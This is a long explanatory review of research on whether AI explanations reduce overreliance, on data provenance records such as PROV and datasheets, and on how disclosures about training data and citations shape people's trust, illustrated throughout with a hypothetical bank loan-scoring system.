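Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Some made their own decision before seeing it. Others saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their decision after the researchers hid the advice.

When laypeople saw the AI's answer first, the share who deferred to it rose by 8.4 percentage points on average, though this could be due to chance once the analysis accounts for differences between participants. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those given written explanations. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, describes this as a weak point in the doctors' resistance to bad advice.

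However, final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for laypeople and physicians. The case for making people decide first therefore depends mostly on how they behaved when the AI erred, and each layperson saw only two photographs that the AI got wrong. It also depends on the same doubtful measure of deference. If a bank made its loan officers record their own decisions before seeing the score, it would learn how often the score changed their minds, but this experiment gives little reason to expect their final decisions to be more accurate.

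### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

A third medical experiment seems to show that explanations help doctors a great deal. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each. The radiologists typed in each diagnosis after seeing a short description of the case and at least one scan.

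One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
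| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the text that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and it was 7.2 points larger than the gain from short answers.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed about as much wrong advice as those who saw short answers. They followed right advice more often, in 91% to 94% of cases compared with 81% to 90% for short answers. Spitzer and colleagues believe that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes, which may be true in comparison with seeing a list of five diagnoses. The researchers suggest that people feel a list covers every possibility, so they stop looking for others.

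GPT-4 also gave better advice when asked to reason step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Radiologists followed right advice about nine times out of ten, so one more right answer could have raised their accuracy by up to 4.5 points. That could account for more than half of the 7.2-point lead, even if the radiologists got no better at telling right advice from wrong.

To test their result, Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for differences in the radiologists' experience and skills. Step-by-step reasoning still led short answers by about 7 points, but the lead was no longer statistically significant at the usual level. When they adjusted for time spent and text length, the lead shrank to 2.5 points. Step-by-step reasoning did, however, stay ahead when they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct.

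The strictest test used only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, and radiologists shown five diagnoses did slightly better (95.8% correct, compared with 94.0%). Spitzer and colleagues point out that this test leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. But the formats gave different advice in those cases, so they can't be used to measure the effect of the explanations alone.

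The experiment had only 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, so it can't rule out a real benefit from the reasoning. It is good evidence that asking a model to reason step by step can lead to better decisions, but much weaker evidence that reading the steps helps doctors catch errors. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, so on average their corrections did not improve on its answers.

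The experiments with laypeople and radiologists conflict less than their main results suggest. Laypeople followed more wrong advice with a written explanation than with a bare answer. Radiologists followed much more wrong advice with the list of five diagnoses than with short answers, and about as much with step-by-step reasoning as with short answers. Neither group became better at rejecting wrong advice. The two experiments do differ on when advice should appear. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnoses only if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, which is a reason to be careful about always making doctors form a hypothesis before they see the advice.

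Specialists may get a small benefit from explanations designed for them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* describes a test with 76 dermatologists. Their average accuracy was 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with predictions and explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The same dermatologists worked under both conditions. Haag excluded experiments with this design from the meta-analysis because practice in one condition can affect performance in the next.

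### Reasons for rejecting an idea

Unlike medical diagnoses, which have right answers, many decisions depend partly on taste. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied a real competition for new ideas in health care, run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 entries should go through to the next round. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

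Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than those without it. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the consultancy Okoone on a later version of the study, puts agreement at roughly 75% with AI and 54% without it. Evaluators without AI never saw the recommendations, so the 54% measures how often they agreed by coincidence.

The written reasons had the most influence on subjective criteria, where evaluators had fewer facts to check. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier paper on the same experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, distinguishes objective criteria, which evaluators could judge from facts, from subjective ones, which called for personal judgement. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on objective grounds, seeing the reasons made no significant difference to how often evaluators agreed. When the grounds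 were subjective, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw the reasons.

The study's 72 "experts" were as susceptible as everyone else, which seems to contradict the claim that expertise protects people. But they were people with a connection to MIT Solve, including employees, reviewers and financial sponsors. They knew the competition, but not necessarily whether a particular medical device was likely to work.

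Evaluators who clicked the mouse more when GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had seen its reasons. The extra clicking may reflect more careful checking, but this doesn't show that checking caused them to disagree, because someone who already disagrees has more reason to look for evidence.

Two versions of the study differ on whether explained advice is better than no AI. In the 2025 version, people made better decisions with AI advice than alone, whether or not the advice was explained. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions. Evaluators who saw reasons followed more of GPT-4's mistaken rejections, and so turned down more ideas that an expert panel thought should advance. In both versions, explained advice was no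 better than unexplained advice.

Decision quality here means agreement with a panel of four experts, who could be wrong about which ideas are promising. Nobody will find out how most of the rejected ideas would have turned out. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. If written reasons made its loan officer too ready to refuse people, the bank's records of defaults would not reveal the problem and might even make her look more careful.

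### Fluent text

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues reported a similar result from another experiment with language models in a May 2026 preprint. Narrative explanations did not make people's decisions more accurate but did make them rely more on the AI, even when it was wrong. In tests with language models published the same month, Lukassen and colleagues found that the written explanations added no measurable information to the figures they described, which may explain this result.

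A confidence estimate may help people catch more of an AI's mistakes than a written explanation does. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues. In one, people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it estimated how likely it was to be right. A language model can write a fluent defence of almost any answer, but a confidence estimate can be low when the answer is doubtful.

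These figures are less certain than they look. The researchers retitled *The Persuasion Paradox* in August 2026, dropping the word "persuasion", and their revised analysis found that differences in how well people caught errors across four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). They now conclude that no single kind of support works for every task.

### When checking is cheap

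Some explanations do reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, and found that people solving mazes followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers when more money was at stake. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the answer noticeably easier than doing the task unaided.

In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI. In easy mazes, explaining the AI's answer by showing its route made little difference to overreliance on the AI, because people could solve the maze about as quickly as they could check the route. In hard mazes, the explanation reduced overreliance, because solving a large maze takes a long time but anyone can trace a marked route and see whether it crosses a wall. The benefit also depended on how hard the explanation was to use, so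 a correct explanation that takes a lot of effort to follow may be no better than none.

This account fits most of the results above. To check the explanation that a mole has an irregular border, a layperson needs to know how irregular is too irregular, and someone who knew that could probably judge the mole without help. An evaluator told that an idea lacks originality has to assess its originality from scratch. In both cases, checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, so people either do the whole task or accept the answer.

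Suppose the loan officer needs 20 minutes to assess an application from scratch. If the explanation is that an unpaid phone bill lowered the score, she can check this against the applicant's file in two minutes. If the explanation is only that the applicant "resembles higher-risk borrowers", she has nothing specific to look up.

The quick check would find only some of the errors. If eight of the system's 20 wrong recommendations came from false information in the files, she could catch those eight. The other 12 might come from true facts to which the model gives too much weight, and in those cases the explanation would match the file. Finding nothing wrong could even make her more confident in a bad recommendation.

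### Biased advice with respectable reasons

The same thing can happen with discrimination. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to work out someone's occupation from a short biography. Participants saw an AI's recommendation, with highlighted words to explain it. Some of the AI's mistakes followed gender stereotypes.

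When the highlighted words were obviously about gender and unrelated to the job, people overruled more of the recommendations that matched stereotypes. When the words looked relevant to the job, people overruled fewer of the mistaken recommendations that matched stereotypes. In both cases, people reacted to whether the reasons looked acceptable, and the explanations didn't help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

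A model can produce biased results from words or facts that look relevant, because many of them are more common in one sex than the other. The bank's explanation might say that an applicant scored poorly because of gaps in her employment. The officer could confirm the gaps in the file and consider them a sensible reason to refuse a loan, without asking whether the model was penalising women who had taken time off to look after children. Only a comparison of outcomes across many applicants would reveal such a bias.

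## How is the origin of data recorded and disclosed?

People need a record of where the data came from to tell whether the debt in an applicant's file belongs to somebody else, which an explanation of the score can't show.

People use "data provenance" for several records that answer different questions:

| Record | What it could reveal at a bank | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the training data | The model learned from very few young borrowers | Where the facts about this applicant came from |
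| Origin of one applicant's data | The debt came from a particular credit bureau | Whether the model learned from suitable loans |
| Sources of a language model's answer | Which line of a bank statement led the model to report a missed rent payment | Whether the statement is genuine |

A bank could publish a full account of its training data and still have no idea where a refused applicant's debt came from.

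### Entities, activities and agents

PROV is a standard format for provenance records, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) builds every record from three kinds of item. An entity is a thing whose history someone wants to describe, such as a file, a table or a model. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for what happened.

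Suppose the bank trained its scoring model on a credit bureau's file of 100,000 past borrowers, after paying a vendor to clean the file. The PROV record would contain these links:

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Model | was generated by | Training |
| Training | used | Training table |
| Training table | was generated by | Cleaning |
| Training table | was derived from | Bureau file |
| Cleaning | used | Bureau file |
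| Cleaning | was associated with | Vendor |
| Vendor | acted on behalf of | Bank |
| Bureau file | was attributed to | Credit bureau |

An auditor can follow the links from the model back to the training table, the cleaning step and the bureau file. PROV also lets the vendor record its "plan", the instructions it followed. Here the plan was to delete incomplete records, so the auditor has a reason to compare the table with the original file.

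| Borrower's credit history | In the bureau file | In the training table | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under three years | 15,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Three years or more | 85,000 | 82,000 | 3.5% |

The file had a column for late payments over the past three years, which the bureau left blank for anyone with a shorter history. A cleaning rule that sounded routine therefore removed all of these borrowers. The model learned nothing from them, but the bank still uses it to score applicants like them. Werder, Ramesh and Zhang warn in *Establishing Data Provenance for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a model trained on one population often performs poorly on another.

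To discover this, the auditor needed the links and also the original file, or at least a count of each group before and after cleaning. PROV allows people to attach such details to an entity but doesn't require them to. Even the full comparison doesn't establish whether the model treats people with short histories badly. To find out, the auditor would have to test the model on borrowers with short histories whose loans have already ended.

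A provenance record also names people who can answer questions about the data. In an example from W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She traces the chart back to a government data set and finds the name of the person who grouped its figures by region for a chart company.

A link showing that an activity used some data doesn't prove that the data affected the result. W3C compares this to an artist who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. If the vendor's software opened a list of postcodes while cleaning the data, the record would show that it used the list, even if no postcode ended up in the training table. Whoever writes the record has to state separately that one entity was derived from another.

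### One applicant's data

Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, used PROV to record individual loan decisions. They worked with Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and built a simulated lender. The lender automatically refused applicants whose estimated chance of failing to repay was above 50% and approved those whose chance was 20% or less. A simulated loan officer decided the rest.

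In one case, a loan applicant earned $90,000 and wanted to borrow $35,000. The record attributes the income figure to the applicant, the credit history to a credit agency and the credit score to FICO. It doesn't trace the data back any further, so it doesn't show how FICO calculated the score.

The system estimated a 35% chance of failure and recommended approving the loan, but the officer refused it. An explanation of the model's output alone would have given the applicant reasons for approval. The provenance record shows that the refusal came from the officer.

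Huynh and colleagues identified 13 kinds of question that people might ask about such decisions. Their demonstration could answer eight, including where the data came from and whether a person had taken part in the decision. They left out three kinds about fairness because experts disagree on how to define it. The other two concerned the lender's procedures, such as how it chose the 50% threshold, and staff would have to document those procedures outside the software.

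Some of the answers are also limited. The record can show that the model received a fact and that an officer reviewed the case, but not whether the fact changed the result or whether the officer gave the case any thought. The researchers had not yet tested whether applicants could understand the answers.

Provenance can also help after someone finds a mistake. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes recording what happens after a decision as well as what led to it. If a credit bureau removes a stranger's debt from an applicant's file, it could use these records to find every lender that had already relied on the incorrect entry. This would work only if the bureau and all the lenders kept compatible records.

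### Datasheets and data cards

Logs can record what happened to a data set, but rarely why. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every data set should come with a written document, like the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. In it, the creators answer questions about why they made the data set, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should use it for, and who will maintain it.

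Several of the questions would be useful to the bank's auditor. They cover whether records are missing information and why, whether anyone removed records, which groups of people the data identifies, and whether the creators kept the raw data.

Gebru and colleagues wrote the datasheet questions mainly for people who create data sets and people deciding whether to use one. They hope datasheets will also help policymakers and the people whose data is included. But a datasheet describes the whole data set, so a refused applicant could not use it to check her own record.

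Unlike an automatic log, a datasheet is supposed to be written by a person. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want data set creators to think about their choices, ideally before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They also say that datasheets are not meant to track provenance or prove what a data set contains.

The loan example shows why an auditor might want both a datasheet and a PROV record. The vendor could truthfully write in a datasheet that it had removed 18,000 incomplete records, without noticing that 15,000 of them belonged to people with short credit histories. The auditor can use the PROV record to find the step that removed them, but not the reason for the rule.

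*Data Cards* (2022) offers a template that is more like a form. For each collection method, the creators fill in the source, the dates, and which of the collected data they included and which they excluded. The bank should have mentioned short credit histories in that last field. The listed methods include surveys, vendors, web scraping and other existing data sets. "Unknown" is also an option, which is better than a blank because it shows that somebody considered the question.

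### Who labelled the data

Many models learn from labels, the answers attached to training examples, such as "melanoma" for a photograph or "defaulted" for a loan. If the labels are wrong, the model learns the wrong answers, and even a faithful explanation of its output won't show that the labels were wrong.

Werder and colleagues write that organisations often assign data labelling to unqualified or poorly trained workers, and seldom disclose this. Datasheets address part of this problem with questions about how the creators labelled the data, who collected it, how much those people earned and whether anyone checked the results.

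In loan data, the definition of a label may matter more than who applied it. One employee might record a default after 90 days without payment, while another makes an exception for a borrower who is disputing a bill. A useful labelling record would therefore include the instructions, who followed them, and how often two people gave the same case the same label.

### Estimating which examples mattered

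Provenance shows which data went into a model but not how much each example affected a particular output. Training data attribution tries to estimate this. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give the standard definition, which in simplified form is:

attribution = error without the example − error with the example

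Suppose the model predicted a 20% chance that a borrower would default, and the borrower repaid. The ideal prediction was 0%, so the error is 20 points. The bank removes one past loan from the training table, retrains the model and gets a prediction of 25%. The past loan's attribution is 25 − 20, or 5 points, so including it improved this prediction. A negative attribution would mean that including it made the prediction worse.

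Measuring the effect of each loan in the training table by retraining the model without it would take another 82,000 training runs. Researchers have developed faster approximations, but critics have found them unreliable for large neural networks, where removing a single example may make no detectable difference.

Nguyen and colleagues asked practitioners what they would want from such a tool. They first interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care and recruitment, none of whom had heard of training data attribution. The people who built models cared a lot about training data because it caused many of their errors. Those who only used the models generally had no interest in it or no time to look into it.

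The researchers then gave 31 model developers a mock-up of a tool for investigating errors in two systems, one that identified birds and one that scored credit. The developers could view one to ten influential training examples. About 64% of their choices were for ten, and nobody chose one or two. The developers wanted to see a pattern, and might have chosen more than ten if they could. They also wanted reliable results, and to know whether fixing one error would change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

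The developers disagreed about which change to the data would be most informative. Some wanted to see the effect of removing examples, others of changing their labels or giving them more weight. The most common need was to find out what data was missing. The standard calculation can't do this because it only scores examples in the training table, which excludes the 15,000 borrowers whom the vendor had deleted.

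### Data sets made from other data sets

The bank's training table has one main source, but the data behind a language model can have hundreds. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes an automated way to trace them. For each data set, AI agents collect its description page and any linked papers, code and blog posts. Other agents identify the data sets used to create it, along with the supporting text and a confidence rating. The system then merges duplicates, discards weak claims and sends uncertain ones to human experts. It repeats the process for every source it finds.

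The team started with 70 leading data sets that developers use to refine language models after their initial training. These led to a network of 411 data sets with 941 links between them. Data sets for mathematics had the longest histories, averaging about five steps and reaching a maximum of 11. One collection of mathematics problems was a source for 16 other data sets.

This much reuse can spread mistakes. The team found two training sets that contained questions from public benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare models. A model trained on those questions may score well because it has memorized the answers. Other developers then build new data sets from the contaminated ones, often without knowing it. A bank would have a similar problem if the loans it used to test its system were also in the training table, because the system's 80% accuracy would then come partly from memorizing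 those loans.

Licences can get lost in the same way. If the creators of a data set forbid commercial use and a developer who copies from it forgets to mention this, anyone who builds on the copy may unknowingly break the licence. In a chain of 11 steps, people have many chances to leave out a condition or copy it wrongly.

OpenDataArena reconstructs these histories from documentation, so it can't find a source that nobody mentioned. It also covers only data sets released since 2020 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. The real network is therefore probably larger than the one it found, though the AI agents could have gotten some of the links wrong.

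### Documentation that nobody checks

In *Exploring the Social Life of Data*, Atkins and Parashar (2026) note that people may clean, combine or recode scientific data without leaving a lasting record, and that the same data set may appear under several names.

They also warn against expecting too much from existing records. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show that nobody has changed the file. A provenance record can show where it came from, and documentation can define its columns. None of these shows that the data suits a particular purpose. The bank's training table could pass all three checks and still be a poor basis for scoring someone with a two-year credit history.

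Scoring documentation doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *AI Data Development* (2025) proposes a system that gives a data set one point for a clearly stated purpose, zero for a vague one and minus one if none is stated. This could encourage people to write more, but a clearly stated false purpose would earn the same point as a true one.

PROV records are also only as reliable as the people or software that write them. The format has a way to record who wrote them, so an auditor could see that the vendor had described its own work. If the bank has kept the bureau file, the auditor can rerun the vendor's cleaning rule and check whether it produces the same training table. This is a much stronger test than reading the vendor's description, and a good reason to keep the raw data.

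### Sources behind a language model's answer

A bank officer might ask a language model to read an applicant's documents and report any unpaid debts. The officer needs to know which passages the answer came from. Asking the model to identify them is not very reliable, at least with older models. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) asked GPT-4o to list the sentences behind its answers about scientific papers, contracts and other texts. When they gave it only those sentences and repeated the question, it produced an equivalent answer about 74% of the time.

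Lin and colleagues call a passage "verifiable provenance" if the same model gives an equivalent answer from the passage alone. The passage is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. In a simple version of their method, the software divides a document into 20 blocks and ranks them by how relevant they seem. It gives the model more and more blocks until the model gives the original answer again, then deletes every sentence the model doesn't need to reach that answer. The resulting passages were about 3% to 11% as long as the full text, and finding them cost only slightly more than asking the original question.

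However, a passage can reproduce an answer that is wrong. Suppose one page of an applicant's file records a debt sent to collection, and a later page records that the agency withdrew its claim. If the model overlooks the later page, it will report an unpaid debt. The earlier page is enough to reproduce that answer, so the minimal passage would leave out the evidence of the error. An officer who read only that passage would probably accept the mistake.

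Lin and colleagues also tested whether people found the passages useful. Eight participants checked answers about a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial document. They saw a minimal passage, search results chosen for their similarity to the question and answer, or no supporting text.

| | Minimal passage | Search results |
|---|---|---|
| Average usefulness out of 5 | 4.75 | 3.1 |
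| Contained the right amount of information | 82% | 21% |

When participants had no useful passage, they often searched the document for keywords, typically trying about two searches and skimming 18 matches. The minimal passages were sometimes too short for a human reader. One named a police officer under "use of force details" but left it unclear whether he had used force or had only written the report.

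The difference in ratings is large, but eight people are too few to estimate it precisely. The study measured how useful people found the passages, not whether the passages helped them catch wrong answers, and the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues showed that these can differ. The high ratings are therefore weak evidence that the passages would protect an applicant from a false debt.

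## Does knowing where the data came from change trust?

Information about a system's data can raise or lower people's trust in the system. People tend to trust a system less after reading that its training data was small or lopsided. But accurate facts that have no bearing on whether a system works can make them trust it more. Most people also overlook serious flaws in training data, even when they can see the data.

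### Datasheets for ordinary users

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) adapted Gebru and colleagues' datasheets for people who use the finished systems. Their version was a web page of questions and answers about how the creators collected the data, which groups of people it covered, what it was suitable for and what problems it had.

Anik and Bunt first discussed an early version with 17 people, only two of whom were experts in machine learning. Nine of the 17 knew nothing about AI systems being unfair, and one reasoned that computers are accurate and so ought to be fair. Sixteen thought that information like this could affect their trust. Participants had little use for the answers about who created, funded and maintained the data, so Anik and Bunt removed them. Those answers might have mattered to the Vienna residents who trusted a carbon calculator because they believed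 researchers had made it.

In the second study, 27 people read about four invented systems and the data behind each one. Two of the systems had data with obvious warning signs, such as small samples, very uneven numbers of men and women, and a history of problems, while the other two had fairly balanced data. The table gives the median ratings.

| | Balanced data | Data with warning signs |
|---|---|---|
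| Trust in the system (6 to 42) | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system (4 to 28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1 to 7) | 5 | 4 |
| How well the page conveyed the data (1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |

People trusted the systems less when their data was flawed, but found the page equally informative either way, as they should if a disclosure is useful. However, the flawed data always belonged to a system for bail decisions and one for reading facial expressions, while the balanced data belonged to systems for university admissions and speech recognition. Some people may distrust a bail algorithm whatever its data looks like. The study also had no group that judged the systems without the page, and it measured what people said about the systems, not what they did with them.

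The interviews are better evidence that the content mattered. Twenty-two of the 27 participants said their trust depended on the information on the page. One of them approved of the openness but considered a 3.7% error rate unacceptable for facial recognition. The other five participants said the page's existence was enough to raise their trust, because it showed that the organisation was trying to be open. For people like these, even a page describing very poor data could raise trust.

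Participants also lowered their trust for debatable reasons. One had assumed that a clever algorithm processed the data, and was disappointed to read that the developers had used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. But most systems of this kind learn from labels that people supply, so this was little reason for distrust.

Eighteen participants found the breakdown of groups in the data the most influential part, and 12 said it gave them a clear picture of possible biases. One imagined being an Indian applicant rejected by a university. If only 1% of the training data came from Indians, he would suspect that the model had been trained on too little data about people like him. An explanation of his own score would not have shown him how few Indians were in the data.

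Experts and non-experts gave similar ratings, although a study this small could easily miss a difference. Four of the nine people who had studied machine learning expected others to struggle with the page, but everyone found it easy to follow except one person who had some trouble with the English. Anik and Bunt did not test how well people had understood it. Three of the experts wanted to know which factors the system used before they judged its fairness.

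One expert in the first study argued against listing a data set's known problems, because people would complain whether or not the system was fair. If a bank's developers agree, they may withhold information that applicants could have used.

### Showing people the labels

A system's results can override what people think of its data. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a website that supposedly recognised emotions in photographs of faces, along with a sample of its labelled training images. About half of the participants saw only correct labels, while the others saw a sample in which half the labels were wrong and some smiling faces were labelled "sad".

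Some participants then saw the system classify four new faces, two White and two Black. In the unbiased version, it classified all four correctly. In the biased version, it misclassified only the two Black faces. A third group saw no results.

Accurate labels raised people's ratings of the data's credibility by about three points on a seven-point scale. The next table shows how those ratings related to cognitive trust, Chen and Sundar's term for the belief that a system is competent and reliable, which was also rated out of seven.

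| Credibility of the data | No results shown | Unbiased results | Biased results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.37 | 4.61 | 3.53 |
| Medium | 4.87 | 5.37 | 3.62 |
| High | 5.62 | 5.75 | 3.66 |

People who saw no results could judge the system only by its data, and their trust varied a lot with how good they thought the data was. Good results raised trust even among people with a low opinion of the data. After seeing biased results, people who considered the data excellent trusted the system about as little as those who considered it poor.

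The experiment also measured two other kinds of trust: an emotional bond with the system and willingness to act on its judgements. Both were higher among people who found the data credible, even after they had seen biased results. Accurate labels made the data seem more credible, which raised willingness to act by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points among people who had seen biased results and by 2.3 to 3 points among those who had seen none. Chen and Sundar consider this a possible source of automation bias. They suggest that people may have dismissed two mistakes in four examples as a one-off.

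The labels in this experiment were unusually easy to check, because anyone can see whether a face is smiling. A sample of the bank's training data would be less helpful to the loan officer, who could read that a past borrower "defaulted" but could not tell from the sample whether the label was right.

### A balanced data set can still mislead

A bank could instead publish a summary, such as the share of each racial group in its data. In *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), the same two researchers tested this kind of disclosure with 597 people. Participants expected an AI to be fairer, and trusted it more, when they saw that its training data was racially diverse. Learning that the people who labelled the data were diverse had a similar effect. The researchers attribute both results to a mental shortcut, the assumption that representative data leads to fair treatment.

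The experiment also invited some participants to give feedback on the system, which increased their feeling of agency. According to Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*, an article from the lead researcher's employer, the invitation did not significantly affect people's willingness to rely on the AI when it was biased. When the AI was unbiased, the invitation made people less inclined to adopt it, especially White participants, who took the request as a sign that the system was less useful.

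Diverse data is not a reliable sign of fair treatment. For example, the bank's vendor could build a training table with equal numbers of men and women but take most of the women's records from a collection agency.

| | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Women | 250 | 250 | 500 |

The bank could truthfully advertise that half of the borrowers in its data are women. But a model trained on this table would learn that women default five times as often as men, because of where the vendor got the records. Sex and default are confounded, meaning that they go together in the data for a reason unrelated to how women in general repay loans. Someone would need both the breakdown of repayments by sex and a record of where the vendor found each group to discover this.

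People rarely notice such a pattern on their own. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), by Chen, Sundar and Eunchae Jang, reports three online experiments in which 769 people evaluated another system for reading emotions. In one version of the training images, the happy faces were White and the sad faces were Black, so the system could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. Another version had only White faces. The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

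Most people noticed no bias in either kind of data, according to *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, a Penn State article about the research. They generally became suspicious only after seeing the system misread Black faces but not White faces. Chen says in the article that people who see biased results ignore the training data and judge by the results alone. This fits the earlier finding that credible data did not strengthen people's belief in a biased system's competence.

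The researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and White participants for the third experiment. Black participants were more likely to notice the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. If this also holds for professionals, a bank whose data reviewers all come from one group may miss patterns that would be obvious to the people harmed by them.

These results seem to contradict Anik and Bunt, whose participants often spotted possible biases, but those participants had bar charts that showed the counts. They also spent about half an hour on the four pages and their questionnaires, and an interviewer then raised the subject of fairness. The people in the online experiments had to work out the pattern from photographs. Charts would probably have helped them notice that there were no Black faces, but a chart of race alone would not have revealed that all the happy faces were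 White.

### Accurate facts about a discriminatory model

Researchers sometimes call information "trust junk" when it raises trust in a model without helping anyone judge it. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested whether such information could make people accept a blatantly racist and sexist model.

The model predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, which Americans must normally pass to practise law. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. It did not use grades, test scores or anything else in the students' records.

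On data about 20,000 real candidates from the 1990s, this model was right 93.7% of the time. The figure sounds impressive, but 94.8% of the candidates passed, so a model that predicted a pass for everybody would have been right more often. The two models differ only in how they treat Black men. Compared with passing everyone, the discriminatory model gains a correct answer for each Black man who failed and loses one for each Black man who passed:

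93.7% = 94.8% + share who were Black men and failed − share who were Black men and passed

The second share must therefore be 1.1 percentage points larger than the first, or about 220 of 20,000 people. So more Black men passed than failed, and the model was wrong about most of the people it predicted would fail. Its overall accuracy stayed high only because it predicted that everyone else would pass, and nearly all of them did.

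An accuracy figure means little without the accuracy of a simple alternative for comparison. The bank's system classifies 80% of applicants correctly. If 85% of them would repay, the bank could make fewer mistakes by approving everyone.

Correll and colleagues asked 83 people to predict whether each of eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw figures on the model's accuracy. A third saw those figures, charts comparing the candidate with others, and profiles of the three most similar candidates.

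| | Basic facts | With accuracy figures | With everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Trust score | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Rating of racial fairness (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

People who saw all the information agreed with 82.6% of the model's predictions, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined. They also followed 89.3% of its wrong predictions, compared with 75.3% for the others. The extra information therefore increased both trust and overreliance.

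All of this information was accurate, but the charts of grades and test scores implied that the model used them. The similar candidates appeared with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so a participant could see a Black man who had passed without knowing that the model would have predicted he'd fail. A company could use material like this for fairwashing without saying anything false.

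More information also made people less critical. In the group with only the basic facts, 12 of the 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and eight said important information was missing. Both complaints were less common in the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out the model's rule, and only three people came close to part of it. One participant called the model fair because it had "no racial or gender bias".

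With only 28 people in a group, each person accounts for almost four percentage points, so the true effects could be much larger or smaller than these. The groups' ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and overall ethics did not differ significantly. Everyone saw the note about the university, so the experiment can't show whether the name alone raised trust.

The model predicted a pass for 0% of Black men and 100% of everyone else. No group in the experiment saw a two-row table of these rates, which would have been shorter than the charts and would probably have made the problem clear to most people.

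### Citations that hardly anyone checks

Language models often add citations to their answers, which seem to let readers check where a statement came from. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how much the effect of citations on trust depends on what is cited. They asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to ChatGPT and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant to the answer, while others were taken at random from other people's questions.

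People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Relevant citations raised trust more than random ones, but five citations raised it no more than one did.

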